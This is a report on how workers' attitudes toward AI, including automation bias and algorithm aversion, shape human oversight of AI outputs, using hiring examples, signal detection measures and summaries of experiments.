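# How Workers' Attitudes Toward AI Affect Human Oversight

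## What human oversight asks of a worker

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person monitors an AI system's output and steps in when it is wrong. Many laws and company rules require this before the output can affect someone's job, benefits, medical treatment or liberty. The overseer is the worker who reviews the output and can accept, change or reject it. Whether oversight protects anyone depends a good deal on this worker, who has opinions about AI, may worry that it will take over the job, and usually has other work waiting.

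Hiring offers an example. *Recruitment rewired*, a report by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, draws on conversations with more than 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. The employers took part voluntarily, not as part of an audit. A case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a recruiting manager whose software asks candidates questions and scores each candidate red, amber or green. The manager can open every candidate's answers and has been trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the greens, may look at some ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as fully automated, even though a human clicked the button. It contrasts them with the decisions of a recruiter who reviews every score and every set of answers, with the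 CVs also available, before deciding.

Suppose one of the red candidates was a strong applicant whom the software misjudged. The manager could have found this out by reading the candidate's answers, but would still have turned the candidate away. That is a missed error, meaning a wrong AI output that the overseer accepts. An overseer can also make the opposite mistake and reject a correct score. Any decision that departs from the AI's output is an override, and overriding a correct output is a wrongful override. A worker who rejected every score would never miss an error, but would be useless as an overseer because they would also reject every correct score.

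### Forms of oversight

People often describe all of this as keeping a "human in the loop", but the phrase refers to different jobs in different fields. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to aviation, where the person is there to prevent unintended harm; to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions; and to machine learning, where the person's corrections can serve as training data. In workplaces, the most important differences are how many cases the overseer sees and what happens if the overseer does nothing.

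The most demanding arrangement requires the overseer to approve each case before it takes effect. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call this a gate. It gives the overseer the most control over individual outcomes, but it is slow. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that overseers tend to start rubber-stamping cases once the volume rises, which is roughly what happened with the red candidates.

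In a less demanding arrangement, software or a fixed rule flags doubtful outputs for the overseer and lets the others through. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives a hiring example in which a support tool clears the applicants whom the AI evaluated in an obviously fair way, leaving the recruiter with far fewer files. The overseer can then spend longer on each one, but no human sees the errors that the filter fails to flag.

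The overseer may also monitor a running system and be able to stop or correct it. Baum and Laux call this a switch, giving the example of a safety operator who watches a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard. The robots keep working unless the operator intervenes. This scales well, but the operator has to stay alert without the engagement that comes from taking part in the work. Monitoring is harder with AI agents, which plan and carry out long tasks by themselves. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that a person cannot approve every action an agent takes, and that whoever monitors it needs some signal that distinguishes bad actions from merely unusual ones.

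A well-known scale of automation levels puts "the computer acts if the human approves" (a gate) right next to "the computer acts unless the human vetoes in time" (a switch). Baum and Laux argue that the two differ in kind, and from the worker's side this seems right. An inattentive worker at a gate holds up the queue, so there is pressure to click. At a switch, work continues even if the worker isn't paying attention, and the lapse may go unnoticed until something breaks.

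Baum and Laux also use the word "overseer" more strictly than most people do. For them, oversight requires preparation and a real position from which to monitor and intervene. Someone who must click "approve" on every file, and does so without thinking, is part of the process but does not yet oversee it. The same person can use a system and oversee it, and in hiring often does, relying on a score to get the work done while also checking the score. They regard this as a conflict that the process should be designed to address, for instance by having someone else review independently.

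*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework in which one person checks single outputs in real time. Above that person are people who watch the system's behaviour in aggregate, and compliance officers who enforce rules and contracts. Some errors are visible only in aggregate. A recruiter who sees one applicant at a time is unlikely to notice that scores for a whole group have dropped.

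Real workflows blur these categories. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) describes recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, who look for candidates in a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Since 2023, a recommender system has first shown them a list of suggested candidates for each vacancy. They can assess the list or skip it and search by hand, and they choose job by job, often based on the industry or how hard the vacancy looks. So the recruiter's view of the AI starts to matter before they judge any single recommendation.

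### Four conditions for catching an error

Gaube and colleagues use a hiring system to show what an overseer has to get right. Applicants record video answers to interview questions. Software transcribes the answers, and a second component, trained on data from 1,000 earlier applicants, scores the transcript from 0 to 100 percent fit. Poor sound makes the transcript less accurate, and it is less accurate still if the applicant's first language is not English. These errors can lower the score for reasons unrelated to the applicant's fit for the job. A hiring manager is supposed to catch such cases.

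Suppose an applicant with a cheap microphone gets a score of 35. The manager can correct the score only if four conditions hold.

The manager has to notice that something may be wrong, which depends partly on what the screen shows. In the example, a warning tool reports the sound quality and the rate of transcription errors. Without it, the manager couldn't tell an unreliable 35 from any other 35. Employers sometimes hide clues for good reasons. Jobindex masks candidates' names, photos and gender in its search results, which guards against prejudice in the recruiter but also removes the most direct sign that a list of candidates leans toward men or women. Even when the screen does show a clue, the manager has to be paying attention to notice it.

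Next, the manager has to judge the problem correctly. Bad sound does not prove that the score is wrong, because the applicant's answers may also have been weak. Telling the difference takes skill in assessing applicants and some understanding of how the software fails. A general awareness that AI makes mistakes is not enough. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) likewise distinguishes knowing that language models produce false statements, or "hallucinations", from catching one in your own work under time pressure.

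The manager must also be willing to act. Sterz and colleagues call this having "fitting intentions", and they describe how a hiring manager can lack them without any ill will. The manager's main job is to invite the best candidates. If the only way to correct an unfair score is to invite someone who looks weaker on paper, correcting it conflicts with that job. Overriding the system may also mean doing extra work or having to explain the decision. Boredom also affects willingness. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, observe that experts are moving from doing a task to checking a machine's version of it, and that the new job can be monotonous and remote from their skills. Workers can also be too willing to intervene. Sterz and colleagues mention some in badly designed jobs who overwrite outputs to feel needed.

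Finally, the manager needs the authority and the time to act. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or an objection that the organisation ignores by default. Lack of time is a more common problem. Faas and colleagues gave participants in their oversight workshops 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each. At about 15 seconds per answer, participants would have had little time to question a grade after reading even a short answer.

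Sterz and colleagues also list four conditions, but they combine noticing and judging into one ("epistemic access", meaning that the overseer knows enough about the situation) and add self-control, which an exhausted or distracted overseer lacks. Keeping noticing and judging separate helps in studying attitudes, because attitudes do not affect them equally. How hard someone looks depends on whether they expect to find anything. A manager who thinks the software is nearly always right has little reason to open the file of a candidate it scored 35, while one who thinks it is useless may open every file. Attitudes affect willingness just as much, because it depends on whether the worker sees checking as worthwhile, part of the job, and safe.

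Judging depends more on expertise and the available information than on attitudes, and it is mostly the employer who grants authority and time. This division is rough. Gaube and colleagues list prior beliefs among the things that shape how an overseer interprets a clue, so a strong opinion about AI can distort judgment too. Still, attitudes can have only a limited effect, because even the most vigilant sceptic will miss errors when given 15 seconds per file.

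### Attitude, trust and reliance

"Trust in AI" can refer to any of four different things, and much confusion about oversight comes from mixing them up. The example of a recruiter with 100 applicants, five of whom the software has scored wrongly, can illustrate the differences.

| Term | Meaning | How one would find out | In the recruiter's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI attitude | General favour or scepticism toward AI | A questionnaire about AI | Thinks that software has no place in hiring |
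| Trust in a system | Willingness to be vulnerable to this particular system | Questions about that system | Expects this scoring tool to be right most of the time |
| Reliance | Acting on the system's output | A record of decisions | Follows 95 of the 100 scores |
| Appropriate reliance | Following outputs that are right and overriding those that are wrong | A record of decisions, plus knowledge of which outputs were right | The five overrides are the five wrong scores |

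A person can dislike AI in general and still trust a particular tool, as the recruiter in the table does. The definition of trust used here follows *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), which defines trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party and reliance as acting on that party's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) similarly describes trust as a broad, subjective impression of a system and reliance as something that occurs case by case. It also warns that a person might trust a system highly because it agrees with them, without having assessed its advice.

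People can rely on an AI system without trusting it. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) allows for reliance with little or no trust. For example, a recruiter may think poorly of an AI's scores but follow them anyway because 200 files are due by Friday. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) discusses the philosophical question of whether people can trust an AI in the full sense that they trust each other, or only rely on it, as they rely on a boat to stay afloat. The distinction makes little difference to a rejected candidate, because an error the overseer misses does the same harm in either case.

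The amount of reliance also doesn't show whether it was appropriate. A colleague could also follow 95 scores and override five, but pick five that were correct. The two recruiters would have the same rate of reliance, but the first recruiter would have caught every error, while the colleague would have missed five errors and made five wrongful overrides. Over-reliance means accepting wrong outputs, and under-reliance means rejecting correct ones. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) stresses that over-reliance is a behavior rather than a feeling, so a questionnaire cannot detect it. Detecting it requires counting both kinds of mistake. Even a record of decisions can be hard to interpret, because workers do more than accept or reject outputs. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a study of customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, notes that workers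 may accept AI advice, edit it, ignore it or avoid it.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias, one of two terms that dominate the research on why reliance goes wrong, is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking other available information. The term came out of aviation research in the 1990s, in which the psychologist Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier of NASA's Ames Research Center studied the errors people make with automated aids. Skitka, in *Automation*, a final report to NASA, divides these errors into two types. In an omission error, the person overlooks a problem because the aid failed to detect it. For example, the manager might miss a garbled transcript because the hiring software gave no warning. In a commission error, the person follows the aid's instruction without verifying it, or even against contrary evidence, as when the manager rejects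 a candidate the software marked red despite plainly good written answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies the term to present-day AI with much the same meaning.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a person, or that is better than one's own judgment. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named it in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) to describe people who choose a human forecaster over a more accurate statistical model. They give the example of a driver who abandons the usual route on a hunch and loses 20 minutes. The driver will shrug it off, but if the satellite navigation made the same mistake, many drivers would lose confidence in it and hesitate to use it again. The opposite tendency, *algorithm appreciation*, is following advice more readily because it comes from an algorithm (*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, 2025).

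Automation bias and algorithm aversion are tendencies, so a single mistake may not show either one. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) codes every case of following incorrect advice as automation bias and every rejection of correct advice as algorithm aversion. This conveniently puts both on one scale, but it is imprecise. An overseer who checks everything can still miss an error in a hard case without being biased toward the machine. Someone who rejects correct advice from an AI may simply be stubborn if they would have rejected it from a colleague too.

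Some workers are probably more inclined to trust AI than others, but the same person can trust a system too much and too little at different times. The two tendencies have different triggers, and a worker can encounter both in one week. A system that works well for months gives its overseer good reason to attend to other things. Sterz and colleagues describe how this can turn into "learned carelessness" when nothing bad follows. If the system then makes one glaring mistake, the same overseer can start to doubt outputs that are sound.

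Oversight also depends on workers' confidence in their own judgment. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites an idea from Lee and Moray (1992) that people lean toward an automated system when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves. That confidence can vary with the task even when a worker's general attitude to AI stays the same. A recruiter who has hired sales staff for twenty years may overrule an accurate score for a sales candidate who "doesn't feel right", then accept an inaccurate score for a database engineer because they don't know what a good one looks like.

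## Measuring whether oversight works

Measuring oversight means counting both missed errors and wrongful overrides. Every output that an overseer reviews ends up in one of four cells.

| | Overseer accepts | Overseer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **AI output is wrong** | Missed error | Caught error |
| **AI output is right** | Correct acceptance | Wrongful override |

Two rates summarise the table. The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer catches. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of correct outputs that the overseer overrides. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), an experiment on checking AI-extracted data, calls missed errors "undercorrection" and wrongful overrides "overcorrection".

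How many errors remain after review also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If p is the AI's error rate, then

final error rate = p(1 − H) + (1 − p)F

where p(1 − H) is the missed errors and (1 − p)F is the errors that the overseer adds. The formula assumes that an overseer who catches an error also corrects it properly. With only two options, such as inviting or rejecting a candidate, this is automatic. With a score from 0 to 100 or a drafted letter, the overseer may replace one error with another, and the true error rate will be higher.

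Review therefore reduces errors only if pH is larger than (1 − p)F. This condition is hard to meet when the AI is accurate. An AI that is wrong once in 20 cases produces 19 right outputs for every wrong one, so H has to be more than 19 times F for review to reduce errors.

### Sensitivity and threshold

One overseer may catch more errors than another because they are better at telling wrong outputs from right ones, or because they override more readily. Signal detection theory, which describes how people distinguish a signal from noise, can separate these explanations. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed it for studying oversight, and Gaube and colleagues treat AI monitoring the same way.

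In this theory, each output raises some doubt in the overseer's mind. Wrong outputs raise more doubt on average, but a correct output can look odd and a wrong one can look fine. The overseer overrides an output when the doubt passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more errors but also produces more wrongful overrides. Sensitivity is how much more doubt wrong outputs raise, on average, than correct ones. An overseer with higher sensitivity can catch more errors without making more wrongful overrides.

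Researchers calculate sensitivity (d′) and threshold (c) from H and F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% has a z of 0, 84% has a z of about 1, and 2% has a z of about −2. If d′ is 0, the overseer overrides right and wrong outputs equally often, which is no better than chance. A positive c means the overseer leans toward accepting outputs, and a negative c means the overseer leans toward overriding them.

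With few cases, H or F can easily be exactly 0% or 100%, which makes z infinite. Peh and colleagues, who are developing a commercial test of how well people work with AI, use a standard correction that adds one half to the count and one to the total. A worker who catches all four errors in a test then gets an H of 4.5/5, or 90%.

### A trusting and a sceptical reviewer

Two hypothetical reviewers each check 1,000 outputs. The one who trusts the AI rarely overrides it, while the sceptical one does so much more often.

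| | Trusting reviewer | Sceptical reviewer | No review |
|---|---|---|---|
| H (wrong outputs caught) | 40% | 70% | 0% |
| F (right outputs overridden) | 2% | 10% | 0% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.80 | 1.81 | |
| Threshold, c | 1.15 | 0.38 | |
| Errors left if the AI is wrong in 5% of cases | 49 | 110 | 50 |
| Errors left if the AI is wrong in 40% of cases | 252 | 180 | 400 |

Their sensitivity is almost equal, so the sceptic is no better at recognising errors and just needs less doubt before overriding.

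When the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong. The trusting reviewer catches 20 of these errors but makes 19 wrongful overrides, which leaves 49 errors, one fewer than with no reviewer. The sceptic catches 35 but wrongly overrides 95 correct outputs, which leaves 110 errors, more than twice as many as with no reviewer. When the AI is wrong in 40% of cases, the sceptic does better, missing 120 errors where the trusting reviewer misses 240, but making 48 more wrongful overrides. The two reviewers do equally well when the AI's error rate is about 21%.

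This treats all errors as equally bad, which they often aren't. At the 5% error rate, the sceptic catches 15 more errors than the trusting reviewer and makes 76 more wrongful overrides. So the sceptic is still the better choice if a missed error is more than about five times as bad as a wrongful override. That could well be true if a missed error means an untreated tumour and a wrongful override means an unnecessary second scan.

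Peh and colleagues give the general rule for the best threshold. In a simplified form, the overseer should override when the evidence is at least this many times likelier to come from a wrong output than from a right one:

[(1 − p)/p] × (cost of a wrongful override / cost of a missed error)

When accepting a wrong output and rejecting a correct one are equally bad, the evidence an overseer needs before rejecting an output depends on how often the AI is wrong. If it is wrong in 5% of cases, the evidence has to be 19 times as likely to appear with a wrong output as with a correct one. If it is wrong in 40% of cases, 1.5 times is enough. An overseer therefore needs some idea of how often the system fails to choose a sensible threshold.

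Even the best threshold achieves little when errors are rare. If doubt follows the bell curves the theory assumes, a reviewer with a sensitivity of 1.8 and a perfectly chosen threshold would still leave about 44 errors at the 5% error rate. Raising sensitivity to 3 would cut that to about 21. So it matters a great deal how an attitude toward AI changes an overseer's behaviour. A hiring manager who dislikes AI may override its scores on weaker evidence, which only lowers the threshold. If the dislike leads the manager to read the candidates' answers, the manager has more information and sensitivity may rise too.

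Asking people to be more sceptical of AI advice can backfire. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) ran four experiments in which a total of 131 participants classified images with advice from a simulated AI. Participants told to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice performed worse than those given neutral instructions.

The values of H in the example are plausible. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice that draws on several types of data, participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing patient messages drafted by AI caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

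The example keeps H and F fixed while the AI's error rate changes, which is less realistic. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm*, showed 801 people pairs of faces that commercial software had wrongly matched. The reviewers' performance varied with the algorithm, and they caught fewer errors when the software used a stricter security setting. A likely reason is that software on a strict setting wrongly matches only people who look very much alike, and humans confuse them too. A better AI may therefore make fewer errors, but ones that are harder for its overseer to catch.

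### Measures that use a first decision

In many laboratory experiments, participants first decide alone, then see the AI's advice and can revise their decision. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* found this two-step design in 20 of the 22 studies it reviewed. The design lets researchers see what the advice changed.

For numerical judgments, a common measure is weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final judgment − first judgment) / (advice − first judgment)

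If a recruiter first gives a candidate 60 points, sees that the AI gave 80, and settles on 65, the weight of advice is 5/20, or 0.25. A value of 0 means that the recruiter ignored the advice, and 1 means full adoption. For yes-or-no decisions, a similar measure is the switching rate, the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer. Both measure how much the advice influenced the decision, but neither distinguishes a move toward a right answer from a move toward a wrong one.

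Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, dealt with this by splitting the disagreements according to who was right. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often people switched to the correct answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often people kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. Ideally, both would be 100%.

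They tested the measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Without explanations, RAIR was about 30% and RSR about 72%, so participants mostly stuck to their first answer whether or not it was right. When the AI highlighted the words behind its advice, RAIR rose to about 39%, while RSR fell only to 69%, a drop that could easily be due to chance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples raised RAIR more than explanations based on features alone did, but RSR was lower than among people who received no explanation. Participants who saw examples made better use of good advice but were also easier to mislead, which a single reliance score would have hidden.

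RAIR and RSR exclude all cases where the person and the AI initially agreed. Schemmer and colleagues argue that such cases can't show whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. They also see an ethical difference between a mistake caused by the AI's advice and one the person would have made anyway. Excluding these cases makes sense for studying the influence of advice, but for oversight both kinds of mistake count as missed errors.

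The two approaches can give very different results. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 judgments from ten datasets, on tasks ranging from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its advice in only 34% of the cases where it was right, and rejected it in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. The 80% figure leaves out the AI errors that people had initially made themselves. The AI was wrong in 23% of all cases, made up of 13% where people initially disagreed with it and 10% where they had made the same mistake. If they kept those mistaken answers, they caught only about 45% of the AI's errors overall.

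Experiments also tend to contain far more AI errors than real work does. The AI in the hotel review study was 86% accurate, but Schemmer and colleagues picked the reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. That gives researchers enough errors to study, but it also puts the error rate well above the 21% break-even point in the example, so a readiness to override looks beneficial. If such a study reports H and F, readers can put them into the formula with a more realistic p, although people may behave differently when errors are rare.

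### Why override rates mislead

An organisation can most easily measure how often its overseers override the AI, but overseers with the same override rate can get very different results, like the two recruiters who each overrode five of 100 scores. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) calculate that if an AI gets seven out of ten recommendations right and the overseer overrides three, anywhere from four to ten of the final decisions will be correct. Overriding three at random would give 5.8 correct decisions on average, fewer than the seven the AI gets right alone. They also prove that when an AI does better than chance on yes-or-no decisions, an overseer who can't tell right from wrong outputs will never beat the AI on average, however often they override it.

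The override rate also changes with how often the AI is wrong. The trusting reviewer from the example overrides 3.9% of outputs when the AI is wrong in 5% of cases and 17.2% when it is wrong in 40%, without becoming more sceptical. The sceptical reviewer would also override 17.2% of outputs if the AI were wrong in 12% of cases. A manager who saw only the 17.2% rate could not tell these two situations apart, though the trusting reviewer would leave 252 errors per 1,000 cases and the sceptical reviewer 124. This is a serious problem for studies of courts, welfare agencies and firms, where the override rate may be the only number on record.

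There is no correct override rate, and *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on a normal acceptance rate either. Extreme rates can still be informative. An overseer who never overrides the AI has caught no errors. The work of Schoeffer and colleagues implies that if an AI's yes-or-no outputs are right 95% of the time, overriding more than 10% of them must make the results worse, even if the overseer catches every error.

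Final accuracy can also be a misleading measure of oversight, because people can improve their results just by accepting more advice if most of it is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised the share of cases that participants handled appropriately by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the AI presented its advice, but did not measurably improve participants' ability to tell right advice from wrong.

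### When nobody knows the right answer

Calculating H and F requires knowing which outputs were wrong. Researchers running an experiment know this because they chose the cases, but an employer usually doesn't. If a recruiter rejects a candidate whom the software scored red, the employer never finds out how that person would have done in the job. The employer eventually discovers its weak hires, but not the strong candidates it turned away.

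RAIR and RSR need even more information, because they also require a first decision made without the AI. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that in many workplaces the worker sees the case and the recommendation together, so there is no such decision to record. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* notes that text from generative AI is also difficult to assess, because a drafted letter or summary often has no single right version. Whether an output is unfair depends on the standard of fairness applied, so Langer and colleagues argue that an organisation has to choose a standard before it can measure how well overseers detect unfairness.

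One way around the problem is to plant errors in otherwise sound work, as in the study of physicians. Peh and colleagues do this in the checking part of their test. They first tried instructing the AI to state a falsehood about the test materials, but it refused all five times, so they now use code to insert errors into its drafts. Planting only errors would reward test-takers who are suspicious of everything, so the researchers recommend also including statements that are surprising but true, and penalizing anyone who "corrects" them.

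## When people follow AI advice too readily and when they reject it

Whether people follow AI advice depends on more than their attitude to AI. Researchers have also studied how often the system fails, whether people have seen it fail, how much effort checking takes, and whose judgment they would otherwise rely on. Much of this research predates 2025 and used tools far simpler than today's AI, but it studied the same basic situation, a person working with a machine that is usually right.

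### Early experiments

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. Skitka's report to NASA appears to describe the same experiment. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching several gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge or the map needed a response. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid was sometimes wrong and that the gauges never were.

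The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six, although the correct information was on the screen.

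Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) took results like these as a reason for alarm about modern cockpits. But the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. They got about 11 more right on the 88 events where the aid worked and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. If people behaved the same way with a worse aid, it would stop being useful once it failed on about one event in five.

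A likely reason the students followed the aid is that the joystick task needed constant attention, so obeying a prompt was easier than checking a gauge. A high opinion of the aid was not the reason. On average, they estimated that it was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%.

Later research found people rejecting algorithms that outperformed them. In the first experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, 361 participants acted as admissions officers and forecast how well real business students had done. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw the true result each time. Others made 15 forecasts themselves, did both, or did neither. All participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for the next ten students.

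Participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even though its forecasts were off by about 22 percentiles on average and their own by about 27. Across all the experiments, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. Dietvorst and colleagues found that even these people were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform. The difference was statistically significant in three of the four experiments that tested it. Seeing a person's mistakes did not significantly reduce the tendency to choose that person's forecasts, although in one task those mistakes were nearly twice as large as the model's.

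*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), suggested letting people modify an algorithm's forecasts as a remedy. The researchers told participants that a model for predicting students' test scores was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. One group had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all. Another could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and a third could change 10 of the 20 forecasts freely. People were considerably more likely to choose the model when they could modify its forecasts, and their own forecasts were more accurate as a result. How much they could modify the forecasts made little difference.

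This is encouraging for getting people to use an algorithm, but less so for oversight. Overseers can already change the output, so outright refusal should be less of a problem. But if they mainly want some say, they may make changes that have little to do with errors. Dietvorst and colleagues cite several studies in which people's adjustments made an algorithm's forecasts worse. They accept this because a slightly worse forecast may still be better than the person's own. In oversight, however, small changes to sound outputs add wrongful overrides.

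*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found the opposite of aversion. Participants gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm. *Stuck on Suggestions* notes that they moved about 45% of the way toward algorithmic advice on average, while people typically move only about 30% of the way toward outside advice. The preference was weaker when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters also relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

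### Why the results differ

The two sets of experiments largely agree about people who haven't yet seen an algorithm fail. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and most people in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments who knew nothing about the model's performance also chose the model over themselves.

Skitka's students are harder to explain, because they seem to have noticed that their aid failed and followed it anyway. But they faced a different kind of decision. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants could stop and decide, once, whether to use the model for all the forecasts that counted, while the students had ten seconds to respond to a gauge while also steering. A low opinion of a system can lead people to drop it when they have that choice, as the recruiters at Jobindex do when they skip the recommended list, but they won't necessarily check each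 output when they have to work with the system all day.

Whether people choose a model also depends on what they would otherwise rely on. In one experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, people choosing between the model and an earlier participant bet on the model more often than people in other experiments who chose between the model and themselves. Because this compares separate experiments, it is only suggestive. There is better evidence from an experiment in which some participants earned a bonus for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, an easier target than others had. They were more confident in their own forecasts and less likely to choose the model, although their confidence in the model was no lower. So people sometimes reject an algorithm because they are confident in their own judgment rather than because they distrust the algorithm.

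Overseers usually compare an AI's output with their own judgment, so they are probably more resistant to its advice than people choosing between two outside advisers. That fits the analysis by Berger and colleagues, in which people who disagreed with an AI usually kept their own answer even when the AI was right. It also suggests that asking workers to decide before seeing the output would make them less likely to over-rely on the AI, but also less likely to accept its advice when it would correct their mistakes.

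Experts tend to rely less on automated advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites a 2005 study in which less experienced physicians were more likely to revise their diagnosis when a decision support system disagreed. The value of this resistance depends on whether the expert has knowledge the system lacks. The professionals Logg and colleagues studied apparently did not, since discounting the algorithm made their judgments less accurate. A recruiter who has spoken to a candidate may well know something that a CV score leaves out.

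People are also less willing to trust an algorithm with a task that seems subjective. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) reviews research on this, with buying stocks as an example of an objective task and recommending jokes as a subjective one. Trust therefore depends on how the task appears to the worker as well as on how good the algorithm is. A hiring manager might accept software's assessment of whether an applicant has the required certificate but reject its assessment of whether they would get along with the team. This could be sensible if software is worse at the second question, but it could also lead the manager to override correct assessments.

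### Studies that find no aversion

Antoniou also ran an experiment that found no aversion to AI. Participants judged whether five answers to objective and subjective economic questions were correct. They were told that the answers came from either human economists or AI chatbots, and they did not systematically favour those labelled as human.

The experiment tested a model that separates two reasons for preferring a human. One is a belief that humans are more capable, and the other is a dislike of relying on a machine even when it is equally good. In the model, the person sees an imperfect signal of an answer's quality, such as how convincing it looks, and combines it with a prior belief about the source:

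expected quality = w × signal + (1 − w) × prior belief about the source

The person accepts the answer if its expected quality is at least c, which is higher for sources the person dislikes. As the signal becomes more precise, its weight w rises and the prior belief counts for less. If people reject AI answers because they think AI is less capable, the aversion should shrink when answers are easy to assess. Better information about each answer won't remove the aversion if they simply dislike AI.

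The distinction between beliefs about AI and dislike of it is useful for oversight, even though the experiment found no effect of either. An employer can address a mistaken belief by showing workers how accurate a system is, but this won't do much about a dislike. In theory, a favourable belief about AI could also offset a dislike of it and leave no visible effect, but Antoniou found no sign of this.

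Other experiments also found no clear preference for humans over algorithms. Antoniou cites a 2023 experiment by Germann and Merkle in which investors cared about returns and had no strong preference for a human or an algorithm to manage their money. In another, by Buchanan and Hickman (2024), people were equally sceptical of human and AI writers once they knew who had written the text. However, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2024) found that information about an algorithm's performance made people use it more, but still less than they should have.

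The null results make it unlikely that workers will reject an output just because it is labeled as AI-generated, but they don't rule out algorithm aversion. Antoniou's participants judged answers from other people or machines without having to give up an answer of their own, whereas the original finding was about people who had watched an algorithm fail.

### Less effort when the AI is good

A worker has less reason to check a system that is usually right. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models this with a recruiter deciding whether to interview a candidate. The recruiter uses a signal from the AI to work out the probability that the candidate is good. The recruiter can then accept what the signal suggests or investigate, at a cost C, and find out for certain.

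A correct decision is worth 1, so investigating is worth 1 − C. The recruiter investigates only if the probability that the candidate is good lies between C and 1 − C. If C is 0.1, for example, the recruiter investigates candidates whose chance of being good is between 10% and 90%, and follows the AI on the rest. With a more precise AI, more candidates fall outside that range, so the recruiter investigates fewer candidates.

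The accuracy of the recruiter's decisions therefore follows a U shape as the AI improves. The recruiter makes no mistakes at either extreme, investigating everyone if the AI is useless and nobody if it is perfect. In between, the recruiter saves effort by accepting some of the AI's errors, so a better AI can lead to worse decisions.

The model depends heavily on the assumption that investigating always reveals the truth. If so, underestimating the AI can only make a recruiter more accurate, because it only leads them to check more. Real overseers also make mistakes when they check, so checking more can lead them to override the AI when it is right.

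To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and pick the candidates with strong mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so the right answers were known. Each recruiter worked with an almost perfect AI, one that was right about 85% of the time ("good AI"), one that was right about 75% of the time ("bad AI"), or no AI. They were told how accurate their AI was, practised with feedback, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The main results cover the last 32 applications.

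| | No AI | Bad AI | Good AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI alone | | about 75% | about 85% |
| Share of AI recommendations followed | | about 53% | about 74% |
| Time per application | 20 seconds | 30 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Accuracy of the recruiters' decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% |

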